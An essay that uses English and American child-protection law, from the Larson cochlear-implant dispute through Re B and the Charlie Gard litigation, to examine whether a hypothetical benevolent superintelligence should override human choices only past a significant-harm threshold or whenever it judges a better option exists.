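# Child-protection thresholds and parental choice as a model for when a superintelligence should intervene

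## Parents, the state and a superintelligent guardian: the question and its terms

Child-protection law determines when a court or public authority may override parents' decisions about their children. Parents can choose a mediocre school, a less effective treatment or a narrower upbringing than an outsider would choose, and the state usually steps in only when the child faces something worse than a poor choice. Courts have had to decide where that threshold lies in disputes over care, medicine, schooling and religion.

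Their answers are relevant to advanced AI. If people one day build a benevolent AI that is far more capable than any human institution and has the power to overrule human decisions, it would need a policy on when to use that power. Decisions about children are a hard case for any such policy because one person chooses and another lives with the result.

### One family in Michigan

In 2002 Lee Larson, a deaf single mother, turned down cochlear implants for her two deaf sons. A surgeon places the implant under the skin near the ear, where it turns sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. *Hearing the Deaf*, by the law professor Alicia Ouellette (2011), describes the case. The family used American Sign Language at home. The school district's signing programme had no room for the boys, so they went to a school that taught only through speech and listening. When they fell behind,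 officials there urged implants. Larson read about the devices and asked people about them before she refused. She wanted the boys to grow up as part of Deaf culture and thought they could choose implants for themselves when they were older.

The dispute reached court only through a separate neglect case. Larson left town for a while and put the boys in the care of a friend, who abused them. A court found that she had neglected them, made them temporary wards of the state and, with her consent, placed them in foster care. The boys' court-appointed lawyer then asked the court to order the implants. He argued that time was short because the surgery works best before about age five, and the boys were three and four.

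After five days of testimony, Judge Kathleen Feeney refused to order the implants. *Deaf mom gets the 'no' she wants* (Mcclellan, 2002) reports that she had "no doubt" they were in the boys' best interest. But she read Michigan law as letting a court overrule a parent's medical decision only in an emergency, and this was not one. A Boston Globe report reposted by Bridges4Kids (2002) adds that Feeney would take up the surgery question herself if Larson permanently lost custody. Although the state already had charge of the boys' daily care, on good grounds, their mother could still decide whether they got implants.

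Feeney thought Larson's choice was a poor one, and so did several expert witnesses, one of whom testified that without implants the language areas of the boys' brains would not develop fully. Witnesses on Larson's side replied that the brain needs language rather than sound, and that sign language meets that need. Ouellette, who sides with Larson, adds that results vary enormously, that children of deaf parents tend to gain much less speech from implants than children of hearing parents, and that the known complications include meningitis and injury to the facial nerve. But most hearing parents of eligible deaf children choose implants, as do many deaf adults. The case is useful partly because of this disagreement, since an outsider who overrules a "poor" choice is relying on a view of what is good for the child, and that view can be wrong or can reflect what hearing people assume about deafness.

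### Why parents decide

The Children Act 1989, the main English statute on children, defines parental responsibility as "all the rights, duties, powers, responsibilities and authority" that a parent has by law. The Act does not list them, but according to CYP Now's *In a Nutshell*, the government has set out the main ones, which include providing a home, disciplining the child, and choosing the child's education and religion. In the United States, parents' authority also has constitutional protection, which Ouellette traces to the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment and to a presumption in the Supreme Court's case law that fit parents act in their children's best interests. A judge who starts from that presumption will seldom go on to consider whether another decision would be better than the parents'.

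*When parents disagree with doctors on a child's treatment*, an article in The Conversation by a Melbourne research team, gives two reasons for letting parents decide by default. Parents usually know their child best, and they carry most of the burden of the decision, whoever makes it. The article also notes that parents often have to weigh one child's interests against those of the rest of the family, and may reasonably settle for less than the best outcome for that child.

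The philosopher Robert Noggle's *Special Agents* starts from an account in which a parent resembles a trustee, or a lawyer acting for a client. The parent has a duty to promote the child's interests and, with it, discretion over how to do so, for as long as he or she does "a reasonably decent job". Unlike a lawyer's client, however, a child cannot dismiss the parent. Noggle explains this by saying that a young child cannot yet see her future self as herself, so a parent has to look after that future on her behalf, which he calls "prudence by proxy". A child has not chosen to neglect her future, whereas an adult who neglects his has in some sense chosen to, so nobody else acquires authority over him.

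This is why "respect people's choices" does not settle Larson's case. It would have if she had refused an implant for herself. But she refused for two boys too young to have a meaningful opinion, so respecting her choice meant letting her make a major decision about their lives. Overruling her would not have respected the boys' choice either, because they had not made one.

### Mill's exception

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the best-known argument against interference, makes an exception for children. Mill argued that society may use compulsion against a person only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Philosophers now call this the harm principle. In the next paragraph Mill limits it to people "in the maturity of their faculties". Those who still need others to take care of them, he writes, need protection against their own actions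 as well as against injury from outside.

Mill turns to parents' choices near the end of *On Liberty*. He argues that a man should be free to do as he likes in his own affairs, but not when he is "acting for another" and claims that the other person's affairs are his own. He complains that his contemporaries have this backwards. They treat a man's children as though they were literally part of him, and resent interference with his control over them more than interference with his own freedom. Mill thinks the state has a duty to watch over any power it lets one person hold over another.

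Mill then makes a fairly modest proposal. The state would make education compulsory up to a certain standard and check it with annual public examinations. If a child could not read by a fixed age, the father might pay a moderate fine. Parents would still choose where and how their children learned, and whether they learned religion. On disputed subjects, examiners would test only what various people believe and on what grounds. Mill firmly opposed the state running most schools itself, because he thought that would mould people to be alike. So he would enforce a minimum and leave everything above it to parents, including choices an examiner might think foolish.

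The harm principle alone does not determine where such a minimum should lie. It can justify interfering with a parent, because harm to a child is harm to someone other than the parent. But almost any imperfect decision disadvantages a child in some way, and if every such disadvantage counted as harm, parents would have no discretion left.

### The two tests

Courts have two main ways of deciding when to override parents. Under the best interests test, which English lawyers also call the welfare test, the court chooses whatever is best for the particular child and treats the parents' wishes as one consideration among others. Significant harm, a term from the Children Act 1989, is a threshold, meaning a condition that an outsider must meet before overriding the parents at all. In England, a local authority must prove that a child has suffered or is likely to suffer harm at this level before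 a court may put the child in care. The best interests test alone has no threshold, so a judge applying it can set aside a tolerable decision because a better one exists.

The Melbourne team gives an example in which the significant harm test and the best interests test lead to different decisions. A child needs an operation, and the parents, who object to blood transfusion on religious grounds, prefer a less effective form of surgery that avoids it. If that surgery is still very likely to treat the condition, the child does not suffer significant harm, so under the harm test the decision stays with the parents. Under the best interests test they would probably lose, because the doctors can offer a more effective operation, though a judge might give the family's religion some weight. Parents who refuse the physiotherapy their child needs to walk again fail both tests.

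In *The zone of parental discretion*, Gillam (2016) gave that name to choices that are not the best for the child but are not harmful enough for anyone to override. Lynn Gillam, one of the Melbourne team, designed it as a step-by-step way for clinicians who disagree with parents to apply the harm principle. Slides from the University of Alberta (2018) set out the steps as questions. The clinician works out what the parents want, what it would do to the child, and whether that amounts to "probable significant harm". The clinician then asks what overriding the parents would do to the child, and whether that would be worse.

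That last step mattered in Michigan because an implanted child needs a great deal of speech training, much of it at home, and Larson had made clear that she would not take part. Feeney also worried that Larson might shun the boys if they had implants, which Larson denied. The boys may well have been better off with implants and a willing parent than without implants, but a court could not order a parent to be willing.

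The outer edge of the zone is less clear than the name suggests. In The Conversation, the Melbourne team rules out options that "may harm" the child, while the Alberta version rules them out only if harm is both probable and significant. Nearly every refusal of recommended treatment may harm a child, so the "may harm" standard would make the zone very small.

Judges applying a threshold can also disagree about what counts as harm. *In re Seiferth* (New York Court of Appeals, 1955) concerned Martin Seiferth, a fourteen-year-old with a cleft palate and harelip. His father refused surgery because he believed that "forces of the universe" would heal the boy. The operations carried negligible risk, and a plastic surgeon testified that in twenty years he had never met a child of Martin's age with this condition who had not had surgery. The trial judge had the procedures explained to Martin, showed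 him photographs of other patients and sent him to meet children in speech classes. Martin had absorbed his father's fear of surgery and still wanted to wait. The Court of Appeals let him, by four votes to three. The majority saw no emergency and thought that speech therapy after forced surgery would achieve little if Martin believed that the surgeons had damaged him. Judge Fuld, dissenting, thought the refusal "far worse than beating the child", since it put at risk Martin's chance of a normal life.

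Fuld kept neglect as the test rather than asking his colleagues to simply pick the best option. He thought that a ruined social life was neglect, and they did not, at least at that stage. Less than twenty years later, New York's courts ordered surgery for a teenager with a severe facial disfigurement, over the mother's religious objection to the blood transfusions it would involve. An account published by the New York Courts cites that case, Matter of Sampson, as authority that the state may intervene even when the child's life is not in danger. The facts differed (Martin himself opposed the operation, for one thing), so the two rulings are not strictly inconsistent. Still, courts can plainly read "harm" more or less broadly.

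### The superintelligent guardian

*On visions of a good future for humanity* describes a superintelligence as an AI that surpasses any individual, firm or society, and that could take control of all key decisions about civilisation and about "the fate of every individual human being". Here, a superintelligent guardian is a benevolent AI of that kind with the power to override human decisions. Its benevolence is an assumption, and whether anyone could build an AI that stayed benevolent is a separate and very large problem.

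Some writers want a guardian of roughly this sort. Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, argues that new technologies are giving small groups unprecedented means of attack while weakening the states that should stop them, and that the only plausible solution is a "supersingleton", a single world authority run by a friendly superintelligence. The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold are less enthusiastic. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, they start from the point that humans treat each other badly, so an AI that merely copied human conduct would be dangerous, and a safe one ought to be morally better than its makers. But a powerful AI that is better at sticking to moral standards can be expected to discourage human lapses, and people would lose some of their freedom to decide. Price and Vold do not think every such loss is bad. One of their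 examples of progress is that people may no longer put children to work in factories. They worry that the losses might end in "a well-curated moral zoo" whose fences nobody notices.

Would the guardian intervene in a family like Larson's whenever it could see something better for the child, or only when the child faced significant harm? And would its grounds for intervening stay narrow once it had set them? Mill gives a reason to take the second question seriously even if the guardian is very good at its job. He thought that the more skilled the administration, the greater the danger of adding unnecessarily to a government's power, because the public would come to look to it for everything.

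The comparison with child protection has limits, and its roles are easy to confuse. The superintelligence takes the place of the state, an outsider deciding whether to come between human parents and their child. *What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have*, a LessWrong post, instead proposes a superintelligence as parent and humanity as its child, with the child's agency growing over time. The two roles need different justifications. On Noggle's account, a parent has authority because a child cannot yet look after her own future, so the LessWrong analogy works only if human adults are like children in that respect. The case for a guardian in the state's position does not depend on that claim. If such a guardian overruled Larson, it would do so for her sons' sake, without having to treat her as a child.

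But a superintelligence would differ from an ordinary state. Feeney knew the boys less well than their mother did and may have been wrong about implants. A superintelligence might know more than either woman, which weakens the argument that parents should decide because they know best. Other considerations in the case would still apply, at least in part. Surgery would still have gone badly without Larson's help, unless the guardian could provide the years of speech training itself. Feeney also worked under a statute she had not written, and the boys' lawyer could have appealed. It is not obvious who would write the statute for a superintelligence or hear appeals against its decisions.

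The two roles may also be hard to keep apart in practice. Directly after exempting children from his principle, Mill exempted what he called "backward states of society", whose members he thought were still in a kind of childhood. He accepted despotism over them provided that it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. A guardian that thought adults' judgement was as far below its own as a child's is below a parent's could extend its authority in the same way, and treat Larson as a child.

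## Taking a child into care: the significant harm test in Re L and Re B

The significant harm threshold comes from section 31 of the Children Act 1989, which sets the conditions a local authority must satisfy before a court can put a child in care.

Those conditions matter because a care order gives the local authority parental responsibility and lets it decide how far the parents may use theirs. The Transparency Project, a charity that explains the family courts, describes the authority as then being "in the driving seat". A judge can instead make a supervision order, under which the authority supervises the child but does not gain parental responsibility. The same conditions apply to both orders.

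### The conditions in section 31

In the UK Supreme Court's *Re J (Care Proceedings: Possible Perpetrators)* (2013), Lady Hale reduced a care case to three questions: whether there is harm or a likelihood of harm, what it is attributable to, and what will be best for the child. If the local authority cannot prove significant harm and its cause, the judge does not consider what is best for the child.

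"Harm" means ill-treatment, or the impairment of a child's health or development. Development includes emotional, social and behavioural development, so a child whom nobody has hit or starved can still suffer harm. Parliament later added the example of damage a child may suffer from seeing or hearing someone ill-treat another person.

The Act does not define "significant", but for harm to health or development, section 31(10) requires judges to compare the child's with what they could reasonably expect of "a similar child". A judge would measure a child with a learning disability against children with a similar disability, not against the average pupil. Ill-treatment needs no such comparison, as Lord Wilson pointed out in the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of B (a Child) (FC)* (2013), usually called Re B.

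The comparison would not have settled a case like Lee Larson's. An English judge would presumably have compared her sons with other deaf children their age, but would still have had to choose between children with implants and children without them. Lady Hale, also in Re B, quoted an earlier judge's warning that courts must be sensitive to a family's cultural, social and religious circumstances. That warning might have helped Larson, but it also leaves the choice of comparison to the judge.

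Judges have also disagreed about whether to explain "significant". Lord Wilson thought they should not try, because lawyers would start arguing about the explanation instead of the word itself. Lady Hale preferred the dictionary's "considerable, noteworthy or important", which government guidance had adopted when the Act came into force. Lord Justice Ward had described significant harm as harm serious enough to justify the state in disturbing the parents' autonomy. Lady Hale noted that this is somewhat circular, since the test is meant to determine when the state is justified in doing so.

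The harm must also result from care that falls below what it would be reasonable to expect a parent to give. (The alternative, which matters mostly for older children, is that the child is beyond parental control.) Judges do not adjust this standard for the parent's own difficulties, and the parent need not have intended any harm. The government's 1987 White Paper, which led to the Act, said that the condition implied no judgement on a parent "who may be doing his best". The fixed standard can be hard on parents with disabilities or psychiatric illness, but the required link to poor care also protects parents whose child is doing badly for reasons unrelated to their care.

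Once the authority has proved all this, the case moves to the welfare stage, where the child's welfare is the paramount consideration. The judge works through a statutory checklist and may make an order only if it would be better for the child than making none. Any order must also be proportionate to the risk, because Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects family life. An order that will lead to adoption against the parents' wishes is lawful only where, in Lady Hale's words, "nothing else will do".

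Under the principle of proportionality, the worst harm does not always call for the most drastic order. Lady Hale recalled a mother who was slowly starving her baby because she could not cope with tube-feeding. Despite the gravity of the harm, the authorities found a way for the child to stay at home. At the other extreme, Lady Hale imagined a child who was almost certain to become an unhealthy "couch potato" like her parents. She thought permanent removal would be unjustifiable even if it were the only reliable way to prevent this.

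### Predicting harm

The House of Lords, then the highest court, decided in 1996 that harm can be "likely" under section 31 without being probable. A real possibility is enough, if a court cannot sensibly ignore it given how serious the harm would be. Lady Hale's reasons were that some harms are so catastrophic that it would be reckless to wait until they are probable, and that it is extremely difficult to predict what a parent will do.

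The prediction must still rest on facts that the authority has proved on the balance of probabilities, meaning they are more likely than not to be true. Re J tested this rule. In 2004 a three-week-old girl died in her parents' bed with 17 rib fractures. A judge concluded that one parent had injured her and the other was protecting the culprit, but could not tell which parent had done it. The mother later moved to another part of the country and set up home with a new partner and his two children. When the local authority there learned about her past, it sought orders for those two children and her own young daughter, relying only on the possibility that she had injured the baby.

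The UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the authority's appeal. Lady Hale explained that a real possibility that a parent harmed a child in the past does not establish that she did, so it cannot by itself support a prediction that she will do so again. Reasonable suspicion is enough for the authorities to investigate, and even to protect a child for a short time, but not for a care order.

The outcome would look less alarming if the authority had used all the findings available to it. The earlier judge had found that both parents colluded to hide the truth and kept the baby away from health appointments so that nobody would see her bruises, but the authority chose not to rely on any of this. Lady Hale thought that some of these findings might have been relevant, and noted that the authority could start new proceedings to make that case. By then the mother had been looking after another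 new baby for more than a year without any known cause for concern.

How likely the harm must be depends on how bad it would be. The 1987 White Paper described balancing the chance of harm against its magnitude, and Lady Hale said in a 2001 case that a fairly small risk of really serious harm could justify action when near certainty of slight harm might not. In Re B she made explicit that the less serious the harm, the more likely it has to be.

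Some invented numbers may make the rule easier to follow. Suppose a judge scored the gravity of a feared harm from 0 to 100, multiplied the score by the harm's probability, and treated the threshold as crossed when the result reached 5. Judges do not actually calculate in this way. A fatal injury, with a gravity of 100, would cross the threshold at a probability of 5%. Lasting emotional damage, with a gravity of 20, would need a probability of 25%. A harm with a gravity of 4 could never cross it, even if it were certain.

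Next, suppose there is a 40% chance that a mother seriously injured an earlier child and, if she did, a 30% chance that she will do the same to this one. Ignoring all other risks, the probability of serious injury is 40% of 30%, or 12%. Multiplying that by a gravity of 100 gives 12, well above the line. But a court following Re J would not multiply the probabilities. It would treat an allegation with a 40% chance of being true as unproved and give it no weight, so without other evidence the authority would lose. If the chance were 60%, the judge would treat the earlier injury as a fact and put the risk to this child at 30%, although 60% of 30% is only 18%.

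The legal rule therefore discards information, and a superintelligent guardian that acted on its best estimates would intervene in cases where a court must not. Some children would be safer as a result. But if it acted on accurate estimates of 40%, six in ten of the mothers it acted against would be innocent of injuring the earlier child. The rule in Re J makes the state bear the risk of uncertainty about the past. This leaves some children less safe, but Parliament and the judges decided that it was justified.

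### Re L: harm that was not significant

The parents in Re L had learning difficulties, and the mother's were very considerable. A judge relied on a psychologist's report to find that their children had suffered significant harm and were likely to suffer more. The psychologist had not been asked to assess that question. She accepted that there was no obvious harm and no malicious or extreme abuse, but wrote that she was concerned about the "more subtle and ambiguous consequences" of the parents' deficiencies.

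The Court of Appeal allowed the parents' appeal in 2006 and sent the case back for a new hearing. Lord Wilson, then a judge of that court, asked whether the case involved significant harm or subtle and ambiguous consequences, because he regarded the two as mutually exclusive. At the rehearing in 2007, Mr Justice Hedley held that the authority had not crossed the threshold. According to Lady Hale's later reading, he seemed to think that the parents' limitations were doing some harm to the children's intellectual development, but not the kind or degree of harm that justified compulsion.

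*Toleration of Diverse Parenting Standards*, an extract from Hedley's judgment on a law-reporting website, sets out his reasoning. He began with Lord Templeman's 1988 statement that the natural parent, whether wise or foolish, rich or poor, is the best person to bring up a child unless living with that parent puts the child at risk, physically or morally. Templeman had added that public authorities "cannot improve on nature". Hedley concluded that society "must be willing to tolerate very diverse standards of parenting", including eccentric, inconsistent or barely adequate parenting. Some children would do worse than others because of this, and he did not think it was the state's job to spare them every consequence. Significant harm had to be "something unusual", or at least more than commonplace human failure.

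As Lady Hale pointed out, Templeman's remark is false if taken literally, because an authority that took babies from unsatisfactory parents at birth and quickly placed them with excellent adopters would undoubtedly improve on nature. She read him as saying that public authorities have no right to do so. Lady Justice Butler-Sloss had warned that if courts weighed real parents, with their known faults, against idealised adopters, a very large number of children would have to move, which she called social engineering.

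Hedley gave a practical reason as well as a moral one for the state not to protect children from all the effects of defective parenting. Even if the state wanted to, he wrote, "it simply could not be done". That is true today because the state relies on ordinary social workers and foster homes. A superintelligent guardian might be able to do much more, and if it could, only the moral reason would remain. That reason does not depend on how competent the state is, but the guardian would have to accept it while knowing exactly which children were worse off as a result.

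His standard has a weakness, though, because a common failing can still do serious damage. If courts took "something unusual" literally, they could not intervene against a harmful practice once enough parents followed it. In her five points of guidance in Re B, Lady Hale instead asked judges to identify the harm as precisely as possible, say why it is significant, identify what is wrong with the parents' care, and consider how likely the harm is. She also reminded them that their task is not to ensure that every child has a happy and fulfilled life.

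### Re B: a child removed because of what might happen

Amelia, as the Supreme Court called her, was born eight weeks early in April 2010. When she was well enough to leave hospital, she went to a foster mother under an interim order, and she never lived with her parents.

Amelia's mother had spent more than 20 years under the control of a violent stepfather, who began a sexual relationship with her when she was 15. She had convictions for fraud and for inventing a defence to the fraud charges, and had left an older daughter behind when she escaped in 2009. Psychiatrists diagnosed a somatisation disorder, which made her repeatedly seek treatment for symptoms that physical illness could not explain. One also diagnosed a mild to moderate factitious disorder, which involves exaggerating or inventing symptoms. Amelia's father had spent about 15 years in prison, mostly for offences of dishonesty,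 but had no convictions after his release in 2009.

For two years the parents saw Amelia under supervision, for an hour and a half on five days a week. Judge Cryan, who heard the case, found that they had "not put a foot wrong" and had given her love and affection "in spades". But he feared that if she lived with them, her mother might take her for unnecessary medical treatment and Amelia might learn to approach illness in the same way. He also thought that growing up in a household full of lies and hostility to professionals might be damaging in itself.

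All the experts agreed that Amelia could go home only with a programme of monitoring and support, but they disagreed about whether that would work. An experienced social work consultant wanted her returned to her parents without delay, and Amelia's court-appointed guardian also opposed adoption. But Judge Cryan decided, on extensive evidence, that the parents would never cooperate honestly. The mother had falsely told the authority that her own mother was dead, and had made 23 complaints about professionals and the foster mother in 20 months. When a relative withdrew an offer to care for Amelia, the mother made an anonymous call to try to obstruct that relative's adoption of another child.

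In June 2012 the judge held that the threshold had been crossed, though "not perhaps in the most extreme way", and made a care order with a view to adoption. The Court of Appeal upheld the order, but Lord Justice Rix wondered whether the case was a "troubling example" of the state acting as a precaution against moral and emotional risk to a much-loved child. The Supreme Court dismissed the parents' appeal by four to one in June 2013, according to its press summary.

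Lord Wilson accepted much of the mother's argument. He agreed with her barrister that many parents are hypochondriacs, criminals or benefit cheats, or hold vile political views, and that their children may copy them, but that the state cannot remove children for those reasons. The local authority conceded that the court might not have found the likely harm significant if the parents had been able to cooperate with the professionals who would have to keep Amelia safe. Their inability to cooperate also ruled out the less drastic options, since any plan to return her home would have depended on cooperation. Lord Wilson saw no reason to regard emotional harm as less serious in principle than physical harm. He also rejected the suggestion that the parents had defects of character but not of parenting, because their character would affect how they looked after her.

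Lady Hale was the only dissenter, and Lord Neuberger, who was in the majority, said she knew more about the Act than anybody. She had "the gravest doubts" about whether the threshold was met, because the judge had not clearly said what harm he feared, whether it was significant or how likely it was. She added that children are often resilient and that some consciously reject their parents' worst traits. But she let his finding that the threshold was met stand, with some hesitation, because she thought a careful judge who had spent weeks with the case would have a feel for these questions that she could not get from the papers.

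Lady Hale dissented on the order. She said the court should have asked what the parents needed to cooperate with before asking whether they would cooperate, and that nobody had properly worked this out. The record was also less one-sided than the majority's account suggested. The mother had attended her antenatal appointments, and there was no evidence that she had subjected her older daughter to excessive medical attention. Both parents had worked with Amelia's guardian and with a succession of contact supervisors. Their relationship with the local authority was terrible, but it had begun when the authority applied to separate the mother from her premature baby without sending the usual letter explaining its concerns. Lady Hale would have sent the case back for a fresh inquiry, because it made no sense to her to say that nothing else would do "when nothing else has been tried".

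### How much the threshold restrains

UKSC Blog, which comments on the court's cases, criticised the result because the feared harm lay entirely in the future and needed only to be possible. A criminal court must be sure before it convicts, whereas a family court can remove a child because of a real possibility of harm. The blog admits that this comparison is imperfect, since a criminal trial deals with the past. Re J is a better comparison, because the judges there also had to predict the future, and the threshold did restrain the state. Unlike in Re J, the authority in Re B had proved a great many facts, but they were mostly about the parents' honesty and temperament, and predicting Amelia's future from them required a large inference.

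Counting parents' non-cooperation towards the threshold is harder to defend. Lady Hale pointed out that parents have no legal duty to cooperate with social services until the threshold is crossed. Yet the authority conceded that these parents' failure to cooperate may have been what took the case over it. Lord Neuberger answered that parents who block help their child needs are giving her defective care, whatever else they do. That is convincing when the child clearly needs the help, as a sick baby does. Here the underlying risk was borderline, so the parents' refusal to accept supervision became much of the evidence that supervision was necessary.

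A mistaken prediction of this kind is also hard to correct. Doctors can examine a broken arm, but emotional harm may take many years to appear. If the child has been adopted in the meantime, nobody will learn what would have happened at home. Appeals are a limited safeguard. The justices agreed that an appeal court should overturn a threshold finding if it was wrong, even if it was not "plainly" wrong, but they stressed the trial judge's advantage in having seen the witnesses. They split on proportionality. Lady Hale and Lord Kerr thought appeal judges must decide for themselves whether an order is necessary. The other three held that appeal judges should only review the trial judge's decision, so the decision stands if they cannot tell whether it was right or wrong.

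That leaves judges a lot of room to draw the line in different places. In Re MA, a 2009 case, a trial judge found that a couple had ill-treated a child who was living with them and had slapped, kicked and hit their own eldest daughter on the head. Their own children were otherwise healthy and well cared for, and he decided the harm to them was not significant. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision by a majority, with Lord Wilson dissenting. So under the same threshold, the state could permanently separate Amelia from parents who had never harmed her, but could not remove children from a family in which a parent had hit a child. The cases differ in many ways, and Re MA may have been a mistake. But an official who applied any one reading of "significant harm" mechanically would be unlikely to reach both results.

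The strongest defence of Re B is that emotional harm can be severe and that waiting for proof would mean waiting until the damage was done. Lady Hale replied that the authority can nearly always apply again if a remote possibility becomes a more solid one, with schools, doctors and relatives watching the child in the meantime. Waiting works better for slow harms like the ones Judge Cryan feared than for sudden ones, which is a good reason to demand more evidence when the feared harm is psychological and distant.

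By the time the Supreme Court ruled, that option had largely disappeared for Amelia. She was three, and the only home she had known was with a foster mother who had been meant to take her only for a short time. Lady Hale thought the care order had been wrong, but acknowledged that adoption was now almost certainly the safest solution for Amelia.

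## Charlie Gard and whether doctors should have to show significant harm

When an English hospital disagrees with parents about a child's treatment, it can ask the High Court to decide what is in the child's best interests, without having to prove significant harm. In 2017 the parents of a baby called Charlie Gard challenged this. They had found another doctor willing to treat him, and they argued that a court should not be able to stop them unless their plan was likely to cause him significant harm.

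### The case

Charlie was born in August 2016 and at first seemed healthy. By October he was struggling to breathe and gain weight, and Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, admitted him. The European Court of Human Rights' *Gard and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2017) records that he had a rare form of mitochondrial DNA depletion syndrome, an inherited disease that deprives the body's cells of energy. He came to depend on a ventilator and could not move his arms or legs. He was also deaf and had severe epilepsy and serious brain damage.

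His parents, Connie Yates and Chris Gard, learned of nucleoside therapy, a powder added to a child's feed. There was some evidence that it helped patients with a different mutation, which mainly weakens the muscles. Nobody had tried it on a human or even a mouse with Charlie's mutation, but an American professor of neurology saw a "theoretical possibility" of benefit. The hospital was willing to try it, and in January 2017 his doctors prepared an application to the ethics committee. Then Charlie began having seizures, which continued on and off for more than two weeks. His doctors concluded that the therapy would now be futile and would only prolong his suffering, and a specialist team in Barcelona agreed.

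In February the hospital asked the High Court to declare that it could lawfully withdraw ventilation and provide palliative care. The parents opposed this and raised £1.3m for treatment in the United States, according to Solicitors Journal's *Appeal judges uphold decision to withdraw life-support for Charlie Gard*. They accepted that Charlie's current life was not worth sustaining without hope of improvement, so the disagreement was mostly about whether there was any hope. The American neurologist, who had not examined Charlie, told the court that the chance of benefit was low but not zero, and that nothing could reverse the structural damage to Charlie's brain. A British specialist said that she and the American "did not really differ on the science". In her view, American doctors will try anything if someone pays for it.

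Mr Justice Francis visited Charlie in hospital and ruled on 11 April that withdrawing ventilation was in Charlie's best interests. He thought the prospect of any benefit was "as close to zero as makes no difference".

### The argument from Re King

The parents' appeal relied on *Re King*, a 2014 case about Ashya King, a boy with a brain tumour. His parents disagreed with his doctors about treatment, took him out of hospital and travelled to Spain, where police arrested them. The two sides had agreed on a treatment plan by the time of the hearing, but Mr Justice Baker still had to approve it because Ashya was a ward of court. He remarked that the state has "no business interfering with the exercise of parental responsibility" unless unreasonable care is causing the child significant harm or is likely to.

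The law academics Auckland and Goold (2018), in *Defining the limits of parental authority*, explain how the Gards' lawyers built on this remark. Parents sometimes want a treatment that no doctor will give. They cannot carry out that decision by themselves, and no court will force a doctor to treat against his or her clinical judgement, so a judge has to settle the matter. The Gards, however, had a willing doctor and the money to pay him. Their lawyers said that this left a judge with nothing to settle, unless the plan put Charlie at risk of significant harm. If judges could step in merely because they preferred another option, every parental decision would be open to challenge. (The Gards did need one thing from Great Ormond Street, which was to keep Charlie on a ventilator until he could travel.)

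The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal on 23 May. Lord Justice McFarlane held that Baker's remark concerned a local authority's attempt to take control of a child, where the threshold in section 31 of the Children Act 1989 applies. The Act also restricts local authorities' use of the inherent jurisdiction, the High Court's non-statutory power to make decisions for children, but does not restrict hospitals in the same way. When doctors and parents disagree, he said, judges should not apply "any other factor or filter" before deciding what is best for the child. He said the judge in *Re King* could let the parents choose because there was no real difference between the two kinds of radiotherapy on offer. Charlie's parents had no comparable alternative, because Francis had found that the therapy would not benefit Charlie at all.

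Three Supreme Court justices, Lady Hale, Lord Kerr and Lord Wilson, refused permission for a further appeal on 8 June. Lady Hale gave their reasons in the Supreme Court's *Determination of application for permission to appeal* (2017). The Children Act makes the child's welfare paramount in any court proceedings about his upbringing. A child at the centre of a serious dispute also needs an independent voice, and Charlie's court-appointed guardian agreed with the hospital. Lady Hale said significant harm is the test for compulsorily removing a child from home, not for hospitals "asking for guidance" about treatment. Parents cannot insist on treatment "by anyone" if it is not in the child's best interests.

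This is a good account of what English law was, but a less convincing one of what it should be. "Guidance" understates an order that stopped two parents from taking their son to another doctor and allowed the hospital to let him die. Charlie died in July 2017. The justices also never dealt directly with the argument that a willing second doctor changes the position, as Auckland and Goold point out.

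### Whether the treatment would have harmed him

The judges also thought the Gards would have lost under their own test. The Court of Appeal said that Francis would certainly have found significant harm if asked to consider it. It accepted that the powder itself was fairly benign and might at most upset Charlie's bowels. But to receive it, Charlie would have had to continue with ventilation and suctioning, and doctors believed he could probably feel pain even though he could not show it.

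The European Court of Human Rights relied on this finding when it rejected the parents' complaint on 27 June. It noted that there was a broad international consensus that a child's best interests must be paramount, but that its own case law offered little guidance on such unusual facts. It did not have to decide whether the parents had the right test, because the British courts had found a risk of significant harm anyway.

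The finding of significant harm has some weaknesses. The trial judge had not been asked to decide the point, so the appeal judges inferred it from what he had said about Charlie's best interests. The finding also depends on what counts as part of the parents' plan. Neefjes (2023), in *The Effects of Introducing a Harm Threshold for Medical Treatment Decisions*, suggests that a court might not have found significant harm if it had considered the therapy's side effects separately from the burden of ventilation. Considering them together seems more reasonable, because Charlie could not have had the therapy without the ventilator. Still, the finding meant that *Gard* did not test what should happen when parents want something that is neither best for the child nor significantly harmful.

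A significant harm threshold might have left the decision with the parents in the 2018 case of Alfie Evans, a toddler with a degenerative brain condition. Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, wanted to withdraw ventilation, and his parents wanted to move him to a hospital in Rome. Every court again applied the best interests test and ruled against the parents. But Neefjes lists this among the recent cases in which the courts accepted that the child was unable to suffer, and it would be hard to show that more time on a ventilator significantly harms a child who cannot suffer.

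Hospitals do not always win under the best interests test. In 2019 a judge let treatment continue for Tafida Raqeeb, who needed a ventilator but was otherwise stable, because she had minimal awareness and the treatment placed little burden on her. In the later case of Pippa Knight, her mother's lawyers argued that treatment could not harm a child who was unable to suffer, but the judge still counted the daily medical interventions as burdens on Pippa.

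### The dispute over a threshold

Auckland and Goold changed their position after the *Gard* case. In 2018 they thought that the courts had "understandably rejected" a significant harm threshold, since judges would end up arguing about what harm means and would have to examine parents' reasoning more directly. In *Parental Rights, Best Interests and Significant Harms* (2019), they argue that the courts can intervene too easily. They think parents should be able to choose among the available medical options unless their choice carries "a serious risk of significant harm", in which case a court should decide by the child's best interests. This would give medical disputes the same two steps as a care case.

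Requiring doctors to show significant harm would give legal protection to Gillam's zone of parental discretion. *How should we decide how to treat the child* (Archard, Cave and Brierley, 2023) argues for keeping the best interests test. Archard is a philosopher, Cave a law professor and Brierley a bioethicist based at Great Ormond Street. They point out that a harm threshold does not by itself let parents decide. Suppose that parents and doctors prefer different treatments and agree that neither would do significant harm. A harm test rules out neither option, so the parents' choice prevails only if the law also presumes in their favour, and that presumption has to be justified.

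One justification is that parents know their child best and care most. Archard and colleagues reply that knowing a child's moods and fears is different from knowing which treatment will work, and that devotion can distort judgement. They quote a judge's phrase from another case about life support, "the flattering voice of hope". Their reply is strong when the disagreement is about medical facts, but weaker when both sides accept the facts and differ over what a very small chance, or a very limited life, is worth. Archard and colleagues rightly say that a reasonable disagreement over values does not in itself favour either side, but the parents will have to live with the outcome for much longer than the doctors will.

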